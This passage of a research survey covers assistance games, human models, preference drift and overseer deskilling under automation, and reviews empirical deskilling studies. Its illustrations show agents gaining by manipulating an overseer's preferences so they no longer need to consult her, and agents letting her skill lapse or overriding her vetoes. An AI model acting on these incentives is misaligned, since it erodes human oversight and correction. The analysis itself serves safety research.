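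They motivate the example by observing that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length. The summary helps because it conceals that the stakes are sometimes low, and a noisily rational human is careless when stakes are low. Whether people respond to summaries this way is an empirical question. The example still differs importantly from the off-switch game because, although the human's noise level is fixed in both, her error rate now depends on what the agent chooses to show her, and the agent takes this into account when choosing.

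## Human models in assistance games: teaching, learning and drifting

An agent that learns from a person's actions must assume something about how those actions depend on what she wants. The off-switch game needed only her policy π for allowing or vetoing one action, but longer games need a fuller human model. Researchers have built several, which differ in how much about her can change during play, but nearly all keep the reward parameter θ fixed.

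### A human without a memory

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the simplest human models in one of the largest assistance games solved so far. A human and an assistant build a house in the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. θ is the finished house, which only the human can see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose 1 for each incorrect placement or removal.

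The human follows a Markov policy π(aᴴ | s, θ), meaning that her next action depends only on the current state of the grid, s, and the house she wants, θ. Once her policy is fixed, she becomes part of the assistant's environment, and the game reduces to a single-player problem in which the assistant can't see θ. The AssistanceZero algorithm trains a neural network to predict the house and the human's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible futures, much as AlphaZero does in chess. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the number of blocks she had to place or break from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

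A Markov human can still correct the assistant, because the assistant's mistakes are part of the state. When the assistant built walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others. But a Markov human does the same thing in the same situation, no matter how often she has been in it. She can't get tired, pick up a skill, or start leaving roofs to the assistant after it builds one well.

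Laidlaw and colleagues adopted this restriction for simplicity, but their data are evidence against it. They recorded five people building houses and found that a model with access to the history of play predicted their actions better than a Markov model did. This doesn't prove that any one player changed, since a model can also use the history to tell skilled players from unskilled ones. They also cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and θ. The result in the original paper is weaker because it allows the human's policy to depend on the robot's current beliefs about θ as well, and a human who keeps track of those beliefs can try to change them.

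### A human who teaches

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is not always her best strategy in an assistance game. In one example, a robot learns from her route across a grid with two areas of high reward. The expert's route, which is the most rewarding for herself, shows the robot where the highest reward is but little else, so a good teacher instead takes a route that points out both areas.

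Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how a human would teach a robot her goal in a cooking task. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but she can't tell the robot which. At each step, each player adds one ingredient or nothing, and they score 1 if they make the right meal.

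The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. If the human acted as if she were alone, she might start a soup with any of the three ingredients, so adding bread would leave the robot unsure. In the optimal solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because it knows she would have added tomatoes for soup. Researchers call her behavior pedagogic and the robot's interpretation of it pragmatic. In a larger version of the game with several possible recipes, pairs who played this way always made the right meal, while a robot that assumed she was acting alone failed up to half the time.

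Earlier algorithms could not solve games of this size because they considered every rule that assigns a human action to each possible θ. With four actions and four recipes, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules. Because the human knows θ, Malik and colleagues' algorithm can work out her best response to each robot plan directly instead of considering every rule. For three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. Their method also covers a noisily rational human, or any other whose choices depend on how much value she expects from each action given the robot's plan. Her behavior can therefore change when the robot's plan does, but her θ stays fixed because the equations give probability zero to any step that changes it.

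The robot is more likely to misread the human if she doesn't teach it. In a test with four recipes, human-robot pairs made the right meal more than 90 percent of the time when she taught, even if her choices were noisy. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time if she was rational and about 40 percent if she was not. A small pilot study found signs that real people teach robots this way, but Malik and colleagues describe it as very preliminary.

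A robot that doesn't expect to be taught can also leave a person unable to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a tower of two blocks, to which the human and then the robot each add one block. The human wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape.

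Suppose the robot assumes that she is perfectly rational but acts as if alone. If she wants the wide shape, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she could start with either block, so she places it at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's probability for the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If b is 0.2, the ceiling is one third, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way they build the tall shape, so she can't get the wide one. The same happens whenever b is below one third. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, since the formula is already for a human who never errs.

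Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the ceiling by having the robot reason about a human who anticipates how a simpler robot would respond:

1. The simpler robot assumes that she acts alone, as above, and chooses its own action with some noise.
2. A human who wants the tall shape sees that a block on top would make her goal clear to this robot, while a block at the side would leave it less certain. She therefore prefers to start on top.
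3. A human who wants the wide shape still prefers to start at the side.
4. The actual robot expects this reasoning, so it takes a block at the side as proof that she wants the wide shape, whatever it believed beforehand.

They prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game optimally if each goal has a best signal that no other goal shares, and if sending that signal sacrifices no value. The proof also takes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational, and this matters in practice. With b = 0.2 and a noise level of 1 for both the simpler robot and the human, their formulas give the wide shape a probability of only 0.31 after a block at the side, so the robot would still build the tall one. The human's noise level has to fall below about 0.37 before her signal changes what the robot builds.

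The reasoning can also mislead the robot when the person has never thought about signals. If she wants the tall shape but starts at the side, the pragmatic robot becomes certain that she wants the wide one. With b = 0.2, it would make this mistake in 40 percent of games, whereas a robot that expected no teaching would be wrong in only 20 percent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to the human's actions whether or not its model of her is correct. This helps corrigibility because she can learn that a block at the side means "wide", whereas no action of hers would work as a signal to the other robot. However, the model assumes that she has already learned this.

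A robot can also change a person's behavior in order to learn from it. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies an agent that commits to a policy before the human chooses hers. In the paper's example, the agent opens and closes doors in a maze while the human heads for a target the agent doesn't know. Each layout makes her take a different path, and comparing the paths reveals her target faster than watching her repeat the same one. The inference depends on her target staying the same across mazes. If a layout made her want something else, the agent would be combining evidence about two different goals.

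### A human who is finding out what she likes

All these humans know θ from the start, but people often have to try things before they know whether they like them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models such a person using a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about learning by trial and error in which a set of options (the arms) have fixed but unknown average payoffs. In each round of the assisted version, the human suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another, and the human sees the payoff. The robot sees only her suggestions. θ describes the payoffs of the arms and stays fixed while her knowledge of it changes.

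Chan and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. If the human already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm she has suggested most. Its expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts.

The same rule can fail indefinitely when the human is still learning. Suppose one arm gives an average reward of 0.5, which she knows, and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. If the second arm gives nothing the first time she tries it, and she always suggests the arm with the best record, she will go back to the first. The robot takes her repeated suggestions as evidence that she likes the first arm best and keeps pulling it, so neither of them finds out that the second is better. More rounds don't correct this mistake,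 as they would ordinary noise, because the robot never pulls the second arm again.

A robot that knows she is learning can prevent this. Chan and colleagues proved that if she suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other, some robot policy brings the average regret per round down to zero. The robot occasionally pulls each arm regardless of her suggestions, and otherwise pulls the one she has suggested most often. The occasional pulls become rarer but never stop, so she gets enough experience of every arm for her suggestions to become reliable.

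A better learner isn't always easier to help. For example, a human who suggests the same arm again after a payoff of 1 and switches after a payoff of 0 does badly on her own, because she abandons even the best arm whenever it fails. But the robot can infer each payoff exactly from her next suggestion, so it can choose as well as if it had seen every payoff itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner acting alone.

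The benefit depends on the robot having the right model of how she learns. The table shows how much a robot's help changed her total payoff in those simulations.

| How the human learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Usually suggests the arm with the best record, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an arm after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
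| Suggests each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors arms she is still unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Explores almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five simulated learners, a robot that wrongly assumed the human knew her own preferences did worse than no robot. A robot that knew she was learning did not always help either. The first learner in the table gained only from a robot trained on her own strategy, and was worse off with robots trained on any of the others. Chan and colleagues say an important next step is to study how real people learn their preferences.

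In another version of the game, the robot had to choose in each round between pulling an arm itself and letting the human pull one. It learned to try the arms on her behalf at first, overriding her to make her later choices more informative. It then let her choose while it watched, and finally pulled the arm it judged best. Chan and colleagues present this as deliberate influence on her learning, and in their model it can only help her, because pulling an arm reveals how much she likes it without changing her preference. Outside the model, it is harder to tell whether an experience has revealed a preference or changed it. If a robot plays someone a kind of music every day for a month, she may discover that she likes it, or she may come to like it because she has heard it so often, in which case the robot's exploration has changed θ.

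### Preferences on a preset schedule

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), θ itself can change. Before the game starts, nature fixes a sequence of preferences, one for each of T rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. Both then receive the same payoff, which the assistant can also see. The sequence can be arbitrary, but neither player's actions can alter it.

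The assistant can't store up knowledge of what she wants, because she may want something else in the next round. The two can instead learn a shared code that assigns a response by the assistant to each of her actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare their total payoff with that of the best fixed code in hindsight. They give efficient algorithms whose average payoff per round approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of that benchmark. Over T rounds, the total payoff's shortfall from that share grows roughly as T³ᐟ⁴, or as the square root of T if the players agree beforehand on how she will announce changes to the code. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

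The guarantee disappears if nature can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved so far. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and the assistant scores 1 for guessing her preference and 0 otherwise. A fixed code chosen in hindsight can handle the two most common preferences, so it scores at least two thirds of a point per round on average. During play, the assistant can guess at most one preference with probability above one half after each signal. For at least one of the three preferences, it therefore guesses correctly at most half the time, and nature can pick that preference in every round. On average, the players score at least one sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed code, however long they play.

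In this proof, an opponent changes the preferences in response to the history of play to make the players fail. An assistant that shares the human's payoff doesn't want her to fail, so the result doesn't show that its influence would harm her. But if the assistant influences her preferences at all, they depend on the history of play, and the positive guarantee no longer applies.

### Telling wishes from mistakes

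A wrong human model can do a lot of damage, but an agent can't find the right one from the human's behavior alone, however long it watches her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality and biases. The agent sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

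For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. Suppose an overseer always vetoes a certain action. She may dislike the action and act on her preferences, like it but always choose the opposite of what she prefers, or have no preference and veto it out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behavior in every situation. More observation can't distinguish them, because the proof already assumes that the agent knows what she would do in every state.

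Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior isn't enough to identify what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both her wishes and her planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so an account in which she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want is about as simple as the sensible one. They also conjecture that some absurd accounts are simpler than the sensible one, such as an account in which she is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do whatever she in fact does. Their argument is that the sensible account has to specify all her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and for wine.

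People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that an agent needs some of these assumptions built in. The researchers in the Minecraft experiments avoided the problem by telling players which house to build, so the researchers already knew θ when they fitted their models of how people act. This method doesn't extend to a person's wishes in general, because nobody can supply θ for those.

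The problem is worse if the human can change. If an overseer starts to approve proposals that she used to veto, her preferences may have changed, her judgement may have improved or declined, or she may have learned something new. Her verdicts alone don't show which of these happened, or whether the agent has manipulated her. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that pushes a person into new behavior by means ranging from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Everything she does afterward is consistent with her having a new goal and pursuing it rationally, but also with her having the same goal as before and the agent overriding it.

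### Why drift renews the reason to ask

Among these models, only the one with a preset sequence includes drift, a change in the overseer's preferences that the agent doesn't cause. A small extension of the +1/−1 example shows that drift has a useful effect on deference. None of the papers above contains this calculation.

Suppose the agent knows that the action was worth +1 to the overseer in the last round. Before each new round, its value changes sign with a probability q that is below one half and that the agent can't affect. The agent is then 1 − q confident that the action is still good. Acting is worth 1 − 2q, and deferring to an overseer who knows her current preference and has accuracy c is worth c − q. By the earlier accuracy threshold, the agent does at least as well by deferring if her error rate, 1 − c, is no higher than q. If she errs 10 percent of the time and q is 0.2, deferring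 is worth 0.7 and acting 0.6, so the agent defers. If her preferences never change, q is zero, and the agent has no reason to defer to an overseer who ever makes mistakes.

If q is smaller than her error rate, the agent can act without asking for a while, but not indefinitely. Suppose q is 0.05, she still errs 10 percent of the time, and the agent doesn't find out the value of what it does. Its confidence that the action is still good after n rounds is

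½ + ½(1 − 2q)ⁿ

This is 95 percent in the first round, 90.5 percent in the second and 86 percent in the third. An agent that looks only one round ahead acts alone twice and then asks. A farsighted agent might ask sooner, since her answer would also be useful later. Either way, drift counteracts the loss of incentive to defer that underlies the problem of fully updated deference.

The benefit arises because the agent can't predict the change. If the overseer's preference flipped every round, an agent that knew this would always know what she wanted and wouldn't need her verdict. An agent that can influence the change can also become certain. Suppose again that q is 0.2 and the overseer errs 10 percent of the time, so waiting is worth 0.7. If the agent could ensure, without penalty, that she still values the action at +1, acting without asking would be worth 1. The agent would gain 0.3 by influencing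 her and would then have no reason to consult her. Even if it could only reduce the chance of a flip from 0.2 to 0.05, acting would be worth 0.9 and waiting 0.85, so it would still influence her and then act without asking.

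## How an overseer's skill changes when an agent does the work

In most of the models described so far, the overseer's judgement never improves or declines. But real judgement depends on practice, and an agent that decides whether to consult an overseer also decides how much practice she gets. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills decline, so she is least prepared when she most needs to step in. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" after applying this argument to present-day AI agents.

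### A skill that depends on use

Running the +1/−1 example for several rounds shows how this can happen. In each round the agent considers a new action, which is good with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier rounds. By the one-round accuracy threshold, the agent gains c − 0.8 by deferring to an overseer with accuracy c instead of acting alone. Suppose c starts at 0.78, rises by 0.03 after each round in which the agent consults her, and falls by 0.03 after each round in which it doesn't. These numbers are invented for illustration.

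An agent that plans one round ahead would lose 0.02 by asking, so it acts alone. Her accuracy then drops to 0.75, and asking in the next round would lose 0.05. The agent never consults her, although she started at 0.78, only slightly below the threshold. Deferring every time would have yielded −0.02, +0.01 and +0.04 over the first three rounds, a total of 0.03. An agent that plans three rounds ahead therefore defers from the start, but one that plans two rounds ahead doesn't, because its total would be −0.01.

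The table shows the total gain from deferring in every round rather than acting alone, after the agent has neglected the overseer for zero, one or two rounds.

| Rounds of deferring | Start at 0.78 | Start at 0.75 | Start at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| 2 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| 3 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| 5 | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
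| 6 | +0.33 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| 7 | +0.49 | +0.28 | +0.07 |

If the agent starts consulting the overseer at once, the gains make up for the losses after three rounds. This takes five rounds if the agent has gone one round without consulting her, and seven if it has gone two. If her accuracy has fallen to 0.5, no better than a coin toss, it takes 23 rounds.

Less consultation means less skill, which gives the agent less reason to consult. An agent can avoid this cycle by treating the overseer's practice as an investment, but whether it does depends on her starting skill. If there is no final round, the agent defers to an overseer who starts at 0.78 as long as its discount factor (the value it places on each round relative to the one before) is slightly more than 0.4. For an overseer who starts at 0.5, the discount factor must be at least about 0.94. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would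 therefore keep a fairly good overseer in practice but would never retrain one who had lost the skill.

Deferring to the overseer so that she can learn also looks less worthwhile as the agent improves. If the agent's actions are good 95 percent of the time instead of 80, and the overseer's skill starts at 0.78, the later gains from deferring take 19 rounds to make up for the early losses instead of three, even though she learns just as fast.

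Two features of the example are open to question. First, it assumes that being consulted is good practice. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's steps stop paying attention to them. Consulting an overseer in that state more often would not improve her skill. Second, the agent follows her verdict even while she is below the threshold, which is the only reason practice causes a loss at first. If judging a case is enough to keep her in practice, the agent could ask for her verdict and ignore it until her accuracy passed 0.8. This would avoid the initial loss of 0.02, but the agent would be overriding her vetoes. Practice on mock cases would avoid the loss without overriding her.

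### Teaching a decision-maker

A published model with the same trade-off appears in Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. A doctor estimates a patient's risk from test results, and an algorithm chooses which tests she sees. The true risk is a weighted sum of the results, with weight aᵢ on test i. The state of the model is what she believes these weights to be, with hᵢ for her belief about test i. If the results are independent and have been put on a common scale, her expected squared error is

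(sum of aᵢ² over the tests she doesn't see) + (sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests she sees)

A test is therefore worth showing her immediately only if her error about its weight is smaller than the weight itself. After m uses of test i, her squared error about its weight is φ(m) times its initial value, where φ falls from 1 towards 0. The algorithm minimizes her total error over time, with a patience parameter δ that sets how heavily later rounds count.

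Suppose three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and she believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The first test is the most informative, but she overrates it so much that she initially does better without it. Her error is 0.0925 if she sees only the second and third tests, and 0.2525 if she sees all three. If using a test once teaches her its true weight, her error in later rounds is 0.09 with two tests and zero with three. Showing her all three tests therefore gives a lower total error if there are at least three rounds. Over three rounds, the total is 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.2725 with two.

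Noti and colleagues proved that some optimal plan shows her the same tests in every round, so the algorithm never needs to begin with easy tests and move on to harder ones. The algorithm chooses more informative tests as it becomes more patient or as she learns faster. If it is patient enough, it always chooses the most informative set.

In this model, the doctor's skill can only grow. If she never sees a test, her belief about it doesn't change, so postponing a lesson delays the benefit without making the lesson harder. The algorithm also can't decide without her. The trap in the illustration requires both skill that decays and an agent that can do the work itself, and this model has neither. Influence is a separate concern in this model. An algorithm that withholds an informative test because the doctor would misread it may be simplifying the problem for her or manipulating her, and Noti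 and colleagues see no formal distinction between the two.

### How reliance and skill feed on each other

Decay is central to Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026). A learner faces a stream of similar tasks. One state variable is her skill s, between 0 and 1, and the other is the share D of tasks that she hands to an AI with fixed skill A. (The letters here differ from the paper's, which uses θ for skill.) The two change according to

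ds/dt = s(1 − s) · [(1 − D)(1 − s) − λDs]

dD/dt = κD(1 − D) · [(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first equation, she learns from the mistakes she makes on her own tasks and loses skill on the tasks she delegates, at a rate set by λ. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1. In the second equation, she delegates more whenever the AI's expected loss, (1 − A)², is smaller than her own, (1 − s)². The parameter κ sets how quickly she adjusts how much she delegates.

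If she kept D fixed, her skill would settle at (1 − D)/(1 − D + λD) wherever it started. With λ = 2, someone who always delegated 30 percent of her tasks would end up with a skill of 0.54. Huang and Vishnoi proved that if delegation instead responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. A curve separates the starting points that lead to one from those that lead to the other. It passes through the point where her skill equals the AI's and the delegated share is (1 − A)/(1 − A + λA).

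With λ = 2 and A = 0.5, that share is one third. A learner with a skill of 0.5 eventually becomes fully skilled if she starts by delegating 30 percent of her tasks, but if she starts at 40 percent, she loses her skill entirely. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the curve moves down, and a learner with a skill of 0.5 ends up unskilled if she starts by delegating more than about 11 percent. Huang and Vishnoi proved in general that a more capable AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to skill loss. Overestimating the AI also increases a learner's risk of losing her skill.

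Huang and Vishnoi also proved that a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI will, after some finite time, perform worse than if she had never had access to it, even if it helped her at first. This result assumes that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If an AI outperformed every human, delegating to it might permanently improve her work, but she would still lose the ability to check it. The model is meant to show which kinds of outcome are possible, and nobody has fitted it to real learners. In simulations and partial analyses, the two outcomes persisted when the researchers changed the loss function, added a second skill, or let the learner learn something from the AI's output.

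Nobody in this model plans to deskill anyone. The learner only compares recent results, much as the one-round agent does in the illustration.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, work at the scale of a lifetime. Their state variables are fluid intelligence X (reasoning about new problems), crystallized intelligence Y (acquired knowledge) and machine capability Z. Without AI, X and Y follow

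dX/dt = μₓ + βₓX + γₓᵧY

dY/dt = μᵧ + βᵧY + γᵧₓX

where the β terms damp each ability and the γ terms let each support the other. Z quickly grows to a ceiling that depends partly on X and Y. As Z rises relative to human ability, it adds to or subtracts from each of the four β and γ coefficients, up to a limit ω that can be positive or negative.

The outcome depends on the signs of those limits. When Jolakoski and colleagues varied them one at a time, positive values raised both kinds of intelligence in the long run and negative values lowered both. If reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, the stable state can disappear, and in another regime the two abilities rise and fall in cycles. The signs are assumptions not yet settled by data, and Jolakoski and colleagues describe the model as phenomenological. The model is also limited for studying oversight because the machine's effect depends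 on its capability and not on how much anyone uses it, so the equations include no choice about practice.

### A better checker can leave a weaker reserve

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows that foresight may not be enough to make an agent keep its overseer in practice, although the illustration suggests it would be. The paper models an organization whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The state consists of the staff's capability K and whether the checker is working. Next period's capability is the fraction q of today's that survives, plus whatever practice and training have added. The organization bears all the harm from missed errors, anticipates the loss of skill, and chooses practice and training to minimize its total expected cost.

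In their numerical example, where staff wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work, the probability of detecting an error is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, 0.25 stands for what untrained people can detect, and G is the checker's contribution, which is zero when it fails. Because of the square root, human capability adds less when G is large. The table gives the results after the checker has worked for a long time.

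| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Capability K | Detection with checker | Detection when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative (G = 2.25) | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate (G = 6.25) | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative (G = 16) | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, one more unit of capability would raise detection from 99.3 to 99.5 percent while the checker works, but from 21.5 to 37 percent once it fails. The organization still chooses not to add that unit, because failures are rare and it can start retraining when one occurs. After ten periods without a checker, the gap in detection between the organizations with the best and weakest checkers shrinks to 6 percentage points. The organization with the best checker is right not to add the unit by its own standard. Over a long history, it misses 8.8 percent of errors,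 compared with 15.0 percent for the organization with the weakest checker, but during failures alone it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent.

Gan and Gan conclude that minimizing expected cost is a different aim from guaranteeing a minimum level of detection. The best-equipped organization's cost would rise by about 15 percent if it were required to stay able to catch half of all errors during any failure.

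The difference matters for an off switch because a failed checker corresponds to an agent whose judgement has gone wrong. An agent that plans ahead values its overseer's skill according to how often it expects to be mistaken. If it has a fault it doesn't know about, like the sign error in Carey's example, it will underestimate how often it is mistaken and let her skill lapse when she most needs it. An overseer can satisfy a formal requirement of vigilance by asking for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse to her, and still be little use if she can no longer tell whether continuing is worse.

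### What happens to people

These models assume that unused skill declines. The closest measurement of this in experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI, either in the three months before the centres introduced the technology or in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 percent of the 648 after it. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were 31 percent lower in the later period.

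A drop of six percentage points in three months would be serious if AI caused it, but the study's design can't show whether it did. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and no group of similar doctors went without AI over the same period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed with the season. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have been trying less hard when they worked without it, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

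Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

- Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last phases were practically the same.
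- Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after, with no significant change.

Six of the thirteen did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same. The AI thus helped beginners only while it was on, and did not change their unaided performance overall.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on it much, since they found no more polyps with it than without. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian trial had no control group, and some beginners performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. The beginners' growing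 experience could also have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced.

Randomized experiments deal with these problems better, though most cover minutes instead of months. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. That half did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17 percent lower on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which is a concern for oversight because a reviewer of AI-written code has to find its faults. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

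Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The groups that had it write or repair their code averaged between 24 and 39 percent. The groups that asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged between 65 and 86 percent. But each group had only two to seven members, and people chose their own way of working, so those who scored higher may have been more curious to begin with.

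*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials, with 1,222 participants in all. In the first, people solved twelve fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of the last three and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and people with AI could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an unaided pretest, the AI group solved 71 percent and the others 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The loss was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved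 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Here too, participants chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not explain the difference.

Such losses can outlast the session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 students, 41 percent of those who had used AI could not recall a single line of their own program two days later, compared with 4 percent of the rest. The students without AI had worked nearly twice as long on one task, so the extra time may explain part of their advantage. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is relevant to the feedback between reliance and skill. Participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could request AI help. They requested it more often when it was cheaper, and those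 who requested it did worse once it was unavailable.

Other experiments found no loss of skill, or even a gain. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had written programs with OpenAI's Codex were later as good at modifying code by hand as those who had learned without it. They also scored 38 percent on questions about arrays, against 11 percent for the other group. In a classroom study, *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), two groups of students took turns using ChatGPT. Their understanding did not differ significantly after one assignment, and the ChatGPT group had a small advantage after the other. An AI that gets a program working may let a complete beginner reach material that she otherwise never would.

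Nearly all these experiments measure whether people acquire a new skill, so they bear on the rise in accuracy that comes from being consulted but provide little evidence about how fast an established skill fades. Long-term records might help, but it is hard to separate cause from selection in them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Practice habits typical of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users but not among those who appeared on the rosters of elite contests. AI may harm only people who use it as a substitute for practice, or people who were going to improve slowly anyway may rely on it more. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German campus three times over six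 months. Daily AI use rose from 52 to 96 percent, and by the end participants doubted their ability to verify answers to the harder problems. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't show that AI use caused this doubt, because it had no comparison group and the set of participants changed.

According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled studies can measure whether people are learning, but only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't record what they can do unaided. Nobody yet knows realistic values for the two 0.03s in the illustration, or whether they are even roughly equal.

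### Requiring practice

Some industries already require regular practice without having those values. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. Some evidence supports such rules. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

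Training people after a failure begins can't replace the skill they already need, because they have to handle the failure until the training takes effect. If capability shrinks by 10 percent each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, staff who need a capability of at least 1 throughout must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

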